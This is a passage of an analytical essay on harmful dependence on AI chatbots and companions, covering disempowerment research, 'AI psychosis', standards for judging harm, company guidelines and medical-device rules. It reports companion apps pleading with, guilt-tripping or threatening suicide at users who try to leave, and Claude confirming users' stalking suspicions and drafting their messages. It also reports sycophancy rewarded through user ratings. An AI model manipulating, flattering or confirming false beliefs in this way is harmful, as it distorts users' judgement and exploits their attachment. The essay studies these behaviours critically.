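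Leaving could be even harder. A young woman who had decided to delete her app after an exam said the farewell conversation made her second-guess the decision. In the worst case, when a user tried to break up with her companion, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the message frightened her and made her afraid to try such a relationship again.

Some of this behaviour can make money. One participant's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she used up her free messages trying to make peace and then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, getting them to act in the product's interests rather than their own. In a simpler example from the Reddit study, Petrova reports that an account-deletion page warned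 users they would lose "the love that we shared".

The interviews are strong evidence that these products sometimes behave badly, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. They covered only 16 people, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, and the participants chose which parts of their conversations to share. The interviews also don't show what the companies intended. A chatbot might end every reply with a question because an engineer wanted longer sessions, or because people rating its replies during training found the questions friendly.

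Under an evaluative standard, the difference in intention may not matter much. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The chatbot may have portrayed that character accurately and so met its specification. But a product that responds to a break-up with a suicide threat treats its user badly, regardless of who wrote the character or how attached the user is.

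### Is the fault in the user, the product or the relation?

People differ in how vulnerable they are to harmful dependence. Petrova reports that users who already had a habit of excessive, vivid daydreaming seemed especially prone to compulsive roleplay. The addiction model encourages us to look for the fault in the user, but being vulnerable doesn't make someone responsible for the harm. We should still fix a chatbot that harms only vulnerable users, just as we should repair a loose step that trips only people with poor eyesight.

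Sometimes we can measure how much the product contributes to dependence by randomly assigning users to different versions of it. For example, a company could give some users a companion that accepts a goodbye and others one that pleads with them to stay. If the second group stayed longer but was no happier, the pleading would be responsible for the extra time. Companies already run such tests to increase use, so they could easily run them to see whether people can leave.

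In other cases, neither the user nor the product is faulty on its own. In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius apply a sociological theory that people depend more on a source of something they need when they have fewer alternatives. If you have only one friend, you may go to a concert you would rather miss because losing him would leave you with no friends. That gives him power over you, even if he never intends to use it.

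On this theory, two people with the same personality and the same chatbot can be dependent to very different degrees. If Ruth's friends all moved away, she would become more dependent on her chatbot even if she used it no more than before. A chatbot that discouraged her from seeing friends would have the same effect, because it would reduce her alternatives. This is a good reason to treat exclusivity as a warning sign and to worry less about affection.

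The theory also helps explain why dependence is a poor measure of harm. Campos-Castillo and colleagues describe a related idea, that people benefit most from a resource when they have few substitutes for it. They mention adolescents in remote Arctic communities who appreciated a chatbot "built like a friend". Such teenagers may be among those who depend on a chatbot most and those who gain the most from it, and losing it could leave them with nobody to talk to.

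When a chatbot encouraged one user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The annotators recorded a harm, though many people would have given her the same advice. Making the chatbot less appealing would not have given her access to a therapist she could afford.

Having few alternatives also leaves people vulnerable when the company changes something. Nguyen and colleagues describe the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Until then, their attachment might have been entirely good for them. With diabetes, we try to keep the insulin supply from suddenly stopping rather than tell people to need less of it. A company that runs a companion app could likewise give users plenty of warning before it closed and let them keep their conversations.

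## When has a chatbot impaired a user's judgement?

A person can depend on a chatbot for comfort and still see the world accurately and make up her own mind. A chatbot can also distort someone's judgement in a single conversation, before any dependence develops. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors define this kind of distortion and look for it in real conversations.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. Someone who lacks money or freedom is not necessarily disempowered in this sense. A prisoner, for example, can still understand his position and act on what matters to him.

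One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might leave her with the right facts but pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs first. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but ask the chatbot to write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment misstates her position, her action conflicts with her values, even though her beliefs and values haven't changed. The definition doesn't favour either side, so a chatbot that made scrubland sound like precious forest would disempower her just as much.

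### What does not count by itself

A person can defer to a chatbot without being disempowered, just as children defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. Daniel, who lets a chatbot settle his personal decisions, is disempowered under this definition only if he ends up with false beliefs, values that aren't his own, or a life that conflicts with what he cares about. By the autonomy standard, he relies on it too much either way, so the two standards can lead to different conclusions about him.

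A change in behaviour or the loss of a skill isn't enough either. Most technology is meant to change what people do, and someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to go where she wants. A lost skill matters if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, as a doctor needs to read a scan. People can also be disempowered without losing any skill, since the woman in the forest example could still write a comment of her own.

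The definition uses the person's judgement before the conversation as its baseline, which makes one common case hard to classify. If a man is already convinced that his neighbours are spying on him and the chatbot agrees, it has impaired his judgement only if he leaves more certain or with further false beliefs.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this with the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what he knows about his own health. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower the patient, but whether she does depends on whether she acts in what he considers his best interest.

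The conversations took place on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each form of disempowerment. It also looked for signs that the harm had occurred where the potential was moderate or severe. The table's rates for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

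| What may be distorted | What a severe case involves | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or gives invented information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

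Severe potential for distorted values or actions depends largely on how much the user delegates. Under the definition, deference alone is not disempowerment, so these rates are not the share of conversations that disempowered someone.

The researchers checked the ratings against people's ratings of the same conversations, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare in ordinary use that a program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass more than 99% of the time. The test also counts a moderate case rated as severe as a success. Anthropic reports moderate potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 245. If Opus had wrongly rated a tenth of these moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. In the other direction, the screening model missed slightly more than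 a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Two of the four authors, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, and Sharma ran all the analysis. Outsiders can't repeat it, because the company holds the conversations. But the results don't make Anthropic's product look good, and the researchers published their prompts, so other companies could use them to rate their own chatbots.

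### What a transcript can't settle

In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that a technical glitch or a colleague's behaviour proved that people were stalking them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It usually agreed with what the user already suspected and rarely made things up. In other conversations, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users asked what to say before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to, and Claude told them what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying.

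Possible distortion was most often about what other people think and feel. A rater who hears only one side of a quarrel can't tell whether the partner really is abusive, and some of Claude's claims about other people were presumably true. The rater can judge whether Claude had enough evidence to be so certain, but the definition is about accuracy, and a poorly supported belief can still be accurate.

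The signs of actual harm have a similar weakness. The researchers looked for actions based on false beliefs and for expressions of regret. The rates they found correspond to roughly 720 conversations with distorted beliefs and 270 with distorted actions. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

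The researchers think these figures are probably too low. They couldn't follow users across conversations, and a person who regrets a message may never come back to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, so they saw nothing to regret. But the figures could also be too high. A man who sends a declaration of love drafted by Claude may regret it because the woman turns him down, even though the message expressed exactly what he felt.

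### What the rates do and don't measure

The study needs a normative criterion to determine which conversations to count, and statistics to describe how common they are. The choice of reference class affects the rate but not the verdict on any one conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. If programmers stopped using Claude, the overall rate would rise even if Claude treated nobody worse.

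Rarity doesn't make a case less bad, and rare cases add up when many people use a chatbot. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

We can't calculate from these rates what share of users have severe conversations, because a few people in crisis may account for most of them. Someone who has 25 conversations a week has 1,300 in a year, but that doesn't mean a typical user with that many has one severe conversation a year.

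### Why do users approve?

The researchers rated more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise was spread over several months. Users also discussed risky subjects more often, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects.

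The rise may partly reflect who gives feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have worrying potential and 500 are complaints about faulty code. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the share with worrying potential rises from 5% to 8.3%, although their number stays at 50.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had made value judgements or taken actions that went against their values, but stayed above average when they had come to hold false beliefs. This makes sense, because people can notice when a message didn't sound like them, but not that a belief is false while they still hold it.

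People rated whole conversations, so these ratings don't show that they liked the distortion itself. They might have liked a franker reply even more. But a company that trained a model on such ratings could still end up rewarding the distortion, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings seems to have contributed to sycophancy in GPT-4o.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and is used to reward other models in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and the preference model selected the answers it rated highest. These were disempowering about as often as the answers in general, so the preference model did not discourage such replies or encourage them much. The result is uncertain because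 another model classified the answers as disempowering or not, and it sometimes classified identical advice differently when one answer added a phrase like "but you know best".

### What is "AI psychosis"?

Journalists and some researchers use the term "AI psychosis" for the most extreme cases. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) mentions Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after his Replika "girlfriend" called his plan "very wise". Most of the evidence comes from news reports. One review found 17 possible cases in the media, but no clinician had confirmed them.

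*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) defines AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged interaction with AI. Nielsen and Osler object that this would include a patient with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after using a chatbot. Such a patient often knows that her worry is excessive, whereas psychosis involves a disturbed grasp of reality, which Nielsen and Osler describe as estrangement from the shared world.

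They are right about the definition, which doesn't even require the chatbot to be the cause. Symptoms that follow a long conversation could meet it even if they came from a divorce in the same week. Au Yeung and colleagues concede that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" may be a more precise term. It no longer implies that every case is psychosis, but the word "induced" adds the implication that the chatbot is the cause, which their definition doesn't require.

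Nielsen and Osler also doubt that the condition is new. In 1810, a patient named James Tilly Matthews was convinced that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him, and people have had delusions about new technology ever since. Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could make previously healthy people psychotic, we might expect many more cases, given how many people use them. That is a reason to doubt that chatbots are dangerous to everyone, but they could still harm some people. Peanuts kill very few of the people who eat them, but they still cause those deaths. Nielsen and Osler accept that chatbots may worsen existing problems.

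The label itself could do harm if people who love a chatbot hide this from their doctors for fear of seeming psychotic. But Nielsen and Osler grant that such a striking term also pressures companies to make their products safer.

Companies seem able to affect how a chatbot responds to delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues sent eight models the same sixteen scripts, in which a user gradually becomes deluded, and had another model score the replies from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it). Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.34. These models are no longer current, but the gap suggests that chatbots don't inevitably confirm delusions.

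### How a suspicion could grow

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users and chatbots can strengthen each other's errors. Suppose Omar wrongly suspects that his colleagues are leaving him out of meetings on purpose. He tells a sycophantic chatbot, which agrees with him. Omar takes its reply as an independent opinion and becomes more confident. His next message is more suspicious, and because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its reply is more suspicious too. If he also stops seeing friends, he loses the people most likely to correct him.

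Dohnány and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the chatbot adapts to a suspicious user, but it is weak evidence about people because the "user" was a language model instructed to act more or less paranoid, and that model may have just continued a familiar kind of story.

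The Claude.ai conversations are better evidence because they involved real users. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the user sought confirmation and built on it, and that potential grew as the conversation went on. But some of these users might have become just as convinced without a chatbot. Two of the paper's authors have also seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics, though they admit that the cause is hard to establish. For example, a person who is becoming manic may talk more to everyone, including a chatbot.

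The term *folie à deux* traditionally refers to a delusion that one person passes to another. Nielsen and Osler object that a chatbot can't be insane, and point out that current diagnostic manuals no longer list the condition separately. Their objection is more to the name than to the theory, since Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand.

### When enough people share a delusion

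The glossary of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as a false belief based on incorrect inference and firmly held despite obvious proof to the contrary, as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The definition excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as an article of religious faith. ICD-11 has a nearly identical clause, according to CISMeF, a catalogue of medical terms from Rouen University Hospital. The Johns Hopkins Guides give belief in UFOs as an example of a shared belief that is generally not a delusion.

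DSM-5 isn't consistent about this. Its chapter on psychotic disorders defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. It mentions people of the same culture only to explain which delusions are bizarre.

Most of the glossary definition is normative, because it depends on whether a belief is true and well reasoned. The cultural clause adds a statistical test of whether the belief is ordinary in the person's culture or subculture. Suppose a chatbot convinces Nadia that it is a conscious prisoner of the company that made it, and no evidence to the contrary can change her mind. If the belief is false and she is the only one who holds it, she may well count as deluded. Now suppose the chatbot convinces 50,000 other people, who form a community with her around the belief. Nadia's reasons are no better than before. But the belief is now ordinary in her subculture,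 so under the clause it is no longer a delusion, although nobody has said how many people must share a belief for the clause to apply.

The clause would work better if Nadia believed that the chatbot had chosen her alone to set it free. Even if 50,000 people each believed this about themselves, none of them would believe it about Nadia. Some Claude.ai users did see themselves as uniquely able to awaken an AI's consciousness.

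The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the objection that the clause makes group delusions impossible by definition and gives no reason why sharing a belief should stop it from being a delusion. The best defence of the clause is that people normally learn from those around them. A child who adopts her village's religion is using her mind as people usually do, whether or not the religion is true, so her belief is no sign of illness. On this view, the number of people who share a belief is a rough clue to how someone came to hold it.

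Chatbots make this clue less reliable. If 50,000 people each reach the same belief alone with the same chatbot, they all got it from one source rather than from one another. They may still be healthy people who trusted a source that is usually right. A psychiatrist could then reasonably decline to diagnose them, but the chatbot would still have disempowered them all under Sharma et al.'s definition, which depends on whether beliefs are accurate and has no exception for popular ones.

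The two approaches can disagree about tarot cards. The researchers list tarot readings among the ways Claude could distort beliefs, but a woman whose friends all believe in tarot would not count as deluded under the cultural clause. That clause makes sense for deciding whether she needs a psychiatrist, but it would be a bad rule for a company checking its chatbot. A detector that flagged only beliefs that were unusual among users would stop flagging a false belief once the chatbot had convinced enough people of it.

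## Whose values should set the standard?

To call a person's reliance on AI harmful, someone has to judge what is good for that person, and doctors have sometimes made such judgements with terrible results. A company can call a popular belief false without deciding how anyone should live.

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the American South, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. He believed that God had made Black people to serve, so he took a wish to escape as a sign that something was wrong with the person. His advice for preventing the disease included whipping.

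We can object to Cartwright's values now, but slaveholders and their doctors would have been the ones applying a normative criterion in 1851, and they would have used their own values. The diagnosis also made those values harder to challenge. A slaveholder who says that running away is wrong can be asked why, but when a doctor calls it a symptom, the question seems to be one for experts, and the patient's reasons for leaving become more evidence of the disease.

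A statistical criterion would not have ruled out drapetomania as a disease, because only a small minority of enslaved people ran away in any one year. On Boorse's theory, it was never a disease, whatever anyone thought of slavery, because a person can flee slavery without anything in them working less well than it typically does. This is a strong argument for keeping values out of medical definitions.

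### The lesson of 1973

The American Psychiatric Association's 1973 removal of homosexuality from its list of disorders is harder to interpret. Naturalists, who think facts alone can define disease, and normativists, who think the definition must also involve values, both cite it as support.

Naturalists hold that the old diagnosis of homosexuality was disapproval presented as science, and that evidence helped to show this. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay men and 30 straight men, and experts who read the results couldn't tell the two groups apart. Normativists answer that psychiatrists changed their minds about whether homosexuality was harmful. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the new position, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's social life, and that homosexuality did neither. Wakefield, who counts a dysfunction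 as a disorder only if it is harmful, defends this reasoning. In a passage that Boorse quotes, he writes that "evolving social values" could make homosexuality harmless whether or not it involves a dysfunction.

Boorse can't claim that psychiatrists corrected a factual mistake, because his theory still counts homosexuality as a disease. He can say that the word "disease" never implied anything bad, but that would have been little comfort to the gay men whose doctors tried to change them with electric shocks. He also replies that if Wakefield's account fits psychiatry but not the rest of medicine, we should doubt whether psychiatry is a medical specialty.

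The normativists seem to explain the decision better. But if harm depends on a society's current values, the psychiatrists of 1950 were right by the values of their time. To say that they were wrong even then, we need a standard that doesn't change with public opinion. We also need to ask where the harm came from, since much of gay people's distress came from the police, employers and families who punished them. Likewise, if a woman is happy with her AI companion until her colleagues find out and mock her, her distress is real, but treating her attachment as an illness would blame it for distress that her colleagues caused.

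Any standard for harmful reliance on AI depends on values, because no fact about how the body works determines how a person should spend an evening. The best protection is probably to state the standard openly, so that the people it applies to can dispute it.

### Five candidates

The simplest standard is present preference, which makes reliance acceptable if the user wants it now. Users generally know their own lives better than a company does, and they have more to lose from a bad decision. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu give this view some philosophical support in *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010). They treat addictive desires as strong but ordinary appetites, and argue that we should presume addicts act autonomously unless we have evidence that they don't. They think disapproval of drugs has biased the usual theories of addiction. Disapproval of chatbots could similarly bias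 theories of dependence on AI.

A standard based on present preferences works worst for people who wish they had different desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants his desire to stop to be the one that moves him. Taking the drug satisfies one of his preferences, but he is a helpless bystander to that desire. Tom, who lost his job because he stayed up all night with a chatbot and has often tried to cut down, may be in this position.

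Neil Levy argues in *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006) that addicts can't carry out a plan over time because their preferences keep reversing, not because their desires are irresistible. Tom may sincerely prefer at breakfast to give up the chatbot, then just as sincerely prefer at midnight to open it. Both choices would meet a standard based on present preferences, even though he can't stick to either.

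Another possible standard is reflective endorsement, meaning whether a person would approve of their own reliance after informed thought. This leaves the decision with the user, and it can distinguish Tom from Ruth, who might talk to her chatbot for just as long and be glad of it. But Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is as addicted as the unwilling one and happy to be. If the drug has made him happy to be addicted, his approval is a poor reason to leave him alone.

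By a wellbeing standard, the willing addict can be badly off even though he disagrees, but applying the standard requires deciding what wellbeing is. If it is feeling good, a man whose chatbot falsely tells him that a publisher loves his novel is doing very well until he finds out. A contented hermit is doing badly if wellbeing is a list of goods that includes friendship. In the worst case, a professional imposes the wrong list on someone who is doing fine, as many psychiatrists did with gay patients whom they sincerely wanted to help.

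A person's ability to fulfill their roles is easier to check. An employer knows whether Tom came to work, and his daughter knows whether he collected her from school, so nobody needs a theory of the good life. The diagnosis of gaming disorder relies partly on such evidence. But a role can be unjust. A man who escaped from slavery stopped doing the work others demanded of him, so he would have counted as disordered by this standard, as he did for Cartwright.

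The fifth candidate is social expectation, or what people in a society regard as proper reliance. The best arguments for it are that customs can contain the experience of many generations and that friends often notice a bad relationship before the person in it does. The strongest argument against it is the treatment of gay people before 1973. It is also unstable for a new technology. If most people came to have an AI companion, having one would probably become respectable whether or not it did them any good, and the standard would then come close to being a statistical criterion.

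For a firmer standard, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic tie the undefined ethical terms in its guidance for Claude to human rights law. This would be a good safeguard against diagnoses like Cartwright's, since human rights law forbids slavery whatever the local customs are. It would help much less in judging whether a man who would rather talk to a chatbot than go to the pub is harmfully dependent, because he has a right to do either.

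### What Anthropic and OpenAI consider acceptable

Chatbot makers have mostly combined these standards. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, bases its standard on endorsement: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, a user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to get better at programming.

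The same passage also appeals to wellbeing. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid fostering reliance when it can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in the person's genuine interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude is meant to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, a standard that resembles the best version of social expectation.

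These standards often agree, but the document doesn't specify exactly what Claude should do when they conflict. For example, a user might endorse a life without friends that is lonely by the standards of most human wisdom. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations feeling better off, and the flattering version of GPT-4o may well have made users feel that way.

OpenAI's approach relies less on what the user would endorse. In October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant", even if someone sees the assistant as a kind of companion. It is a root-level section, so neither users nor developers can override it. Even a user who has thought carefully and wants an exclusive companion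 can't get OpenAI's permission for one by asking. The notes on the latest update, in August 2026, mention clearer principles on relationships with teenagers but no change to this section.

Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Interference with daily life is fairly close to a test of roles, but the definition doesn't say what counts as "unhealthy". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) leaves a similar gap. It sets the aim of serving users' benefit rather than revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them, but someone still has to decide which of Ruth's five hours benefit her.

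Both companies can avoid part of this problem by setting rules for the chatbot's behavior instead of diagnosing the user. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by someone at OpenAI, argues that giving the assistant a made-up past or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence. A company can leave those out without knowing anything about a user's friends, sleep or values.

### Is dependence a defect?

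Two philosophers have argued that healthy adults need other people, though a rule against emotional reliance may suggest otherwise. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, points out in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone begins life dependent on others and that many become dependent again through illness, disability or age. Theories of society as a group of independent adults leave out these people and their carers. Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that we need other people even to become independent thinkers, because they teach us to question our desires and correct us when we deceive ourselves.

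If they are right, reflective endorsement can be too strict a standard. Suppose a man believes that needing comfort is shameful. He talks to a chatbot for half an hour after work, which leaves him calmer and kinder to his children, but he despises himself for the habit and would disapprove of it however long he thought about it. His ideal seems more likely to be wrong than his habit.

Their arguments don't simply favour chatbots, though. MacIntyre describes good communities as networks of giving and receiving, in which the people we help may not be the people who helped us. A companion app gives support but doesn't need any from its user. A person who starts spending all his evenings on the app may get as much support as he did before while giving much less, and a friend who used to count on him will notice. A chatbot that agrees with everything is also a poor substitute for a friend who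 would have told him that he was being unfair to his sister.

### When the system has shaped the judge

Anthropic's choice of reflective endorsement is attractive because it is a way to respect users without approving of everything they do. This standard is weakest when the system has changed the values a person reflects with.

Suppose Clara's companion has told her for a year that her friends drain her and that wanting company is a weakness, and she sees her friends less and less. When a researcher asks her to think it over calmly, she says she is glad they are gone. Her answer is sincere and may be carefully considered, but many of the ideas behind it came from the companion.

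An example with invented figures shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose that half of all close relationships with companions are good for the user. If users would approve of 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, then 75% of the relationships they approve of are good, so their approval is useful evidence. But if companions are so persuasive that users approve of 95% of the good relationships and 90% of the bad ones, only about 51% of the approved relationships are good, barely more than the original half. The danger is real, given that users of Claude.ai rated conversations with the potential to disempower them more highly than average.

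Parents, teachers and novels shape our values too, and we don't dismiss people's opinions of their own lives for that reason, so the companion's influence alone can't be the problem. A better test is whether Clara would have approved of whatever life the companion encouraged. If a companion that praised friendship would have left her equally pleased with a busy social life, her approval reflects the companion's opinions and is hardly any evidence of which life suits her. Her approval deserves more weight if she would have rejected advice that didn't fit.

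It can also be hard to tell whether the chatbot shaped the user or the user shaped the chatbot. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman, Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo and asked for him to be dominant and possessive. The chatbot then added details of its own, including two other lovers. If Leo's possessiveness later changed what Ayrin wanted from a relationship, she had asked for part of that influence. A person who acts autonomously can still have a legitimate complaint about the product, however. Voinea and colleagues hold companies morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because companies can monitor how people use their products and change those products after release.

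### Three ways to repair the test

One solution is to ask people before they begin. Clara could have said at the start how much time she wanted to spend with a companion and whether she would want to know if she stopped seeing friends. The companion could not have influenced this answer, but the answer may be badly informed. Many happily married people would say that they could never grow fond of a chatbot, but they don't know what it is like to live alone after a spouse dies. People also change their minds for good reasons, and an answer given in ignorance shouldn't bind them forever.

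Another option is to ask Clara after a break. A month without the companion would stop the daily persuasion and let any craving fade. It would also give her some experience of the alternative, which she lacked at the start. But a break can distort her judgement in either direction. Some users grieved when the Soulmate app closed, and a grieving person may overrate what she has lost. The ideas about friendship that Clara formed over a year with the companion may also persist after a month without it. If her friends have given up on her by then, she will be comparing the companion with being alone, and may approve of it only because she has nothing else. The break would be a fairer test if she had people to see during it.

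The third repair is to give her full information. One version is to tell her that the companion is a program with no feelings for her, but that would probably change little, because many users already know it. Voinea and colleagues compare conversations with chatbots to games of make-believe, in which people have strong feelings about things they don't believe in, as they do when watching a horror film. They quote a user of a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates someone who has died, who admitted wanting "to pretend it was really him". Ayrin didn't believe that Leo was real either, but she said that he had real effects on her life.

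Information about the influence itself could help more. Clara might be startled by a list of every remark the companion had made about her friends, or by evidence that the company had rewarded it for keeping people talking. But this would not fully solve the problem, because she would judge the list by her present values and might conclude that the companion had been right about her friends.

Each repair fails in a different way, so they work better together. If Clara approved of her life before she began, after a month off with company available, and after reading the list, it would be unreasonable to insist that the companion had fooled her. If her answers differed, we would know which influence to investigate. A company could also test the problem directly by randomly assigning users to a companion that encourages them to see friends or one that doesn't mention friends. If the two groups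 ended up with very different social lives but approved of them equally, reflective approval would be a poor guide for that product.

We could also limit the influence itself and rely less on approval afterwards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this for politics. If a user gives his age, mentions his daughters and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate, it may offer general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him. OpenAI says this is because people could otherwise pretend to be someone they wanted to manipulate. The rule also shows that a company can restrict a method of persuasion without deciding which opinions its users should hold.

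### The widower

Suppose Arthur, a lonely widower, talks to an AI companion every evening. He sleeps well but has stopped seeing his friends. The five standards lead to different judgments about him.

| Standard | Verdict on these facts | A fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Present preference | Acceptable, since he chooses to talk to it every evening | He decides every morning to stop and never manages it |
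| Reflective endorsement | Open, since nobody knows what he would think on reflection | After a month off, he is sorry that he dropped his friends |
| Wellbeing | Mixed, since he sleeps well but is lonely | He was much lonelier before he had the companion |
| Ability to meet his roles | Acceptable, if nobody is counting on him | He no longer visits a brother who needs his help |
| Social expectation | Harmful, if people around him think that a widower should see his friends | His neighbours regard a long withdrawal as proper mourning |

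Arthur's good sleep matters mainly under the wellbeing standard, while his lost friendships matter under several standards for different reasons. Losing them harms him under the wellbeing standard if they were good friendships. It matters under the role standard if being a friend is a role, because he is then failing at that role. It matters under the social expectation standard even if he found his friends boring.

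The most useful missing fact is the order of events. If his friends stopped calling after the funeral and he found the companion six months later, it filled a gap they had left. If he began turning down invitations because he wanted to be at home with it, the companion displaced them. The order wouldn't change a judgment based on his present preferences, but it could reverse one based on his wellbeing, because it affects what his evenings would be like without the companion.

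We would also want to know how the companion responds when he mentions a friend. Suppose he writes that an old colleague has invited him to play cards. Asking when the game starts helps him keep that option open, but if the companion says it will miss him, it makes it harder for him to go, and his later approval of a quiet life would be weaker evidence.

If the companion imitated Arthur's late wife, giving him full information would be an especially weak remedy. He was at her funeral, so he would already know the voice isn't hers. It might be more useful to ask whether the conversations help him live without her or let him avoid trying, though he may not know the answer himself.

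A company doesn't need to settle all this before it acts. The companion could ask Arthur about his friends and welcome the card game. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance would support this, and it takes nothing away from him. Locking him out after an hour would be much harder to justify, because it would override what he wants and might make him lose sleep, without bringing back any of his friends.

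## How do laws and official definitions draw the line?

A company can have its chatbot encourage Arthur to play cards without first deciding what makes reliance harmful. Lawmakers have less freedom to leave this undefined, because a regulator or judge must be able to tell whether someone has broken the rule.

### Which malfunctions must companies report?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a malfunction in *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label, and the intended performance depends on the use for which the maker labels or markets the device. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a separate, nearly identical definition of device failure, which includes any deviation from the specifications.

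This is mainly a specification standard, so a maker can have fewer malfunctions by promising less. A program that finds 90 of every 100 tumours in scans meets its specification if its labelled detection rate is 90%, but the same program is malfunctioning if the labelled rate is 95%.

The FDA partly makes up for this by also requiring reports of harm. Manufacturers must report a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to, even if the cause was poor design or a user's mistake. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury.

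Under the European Union's AI Act, an incident or malfunctioning counts as a "serious incident" only if it causes, even indirectly, one of the harms on a list. The list includes deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A near miss doesn't count, even if a repeat would probably kill someone.

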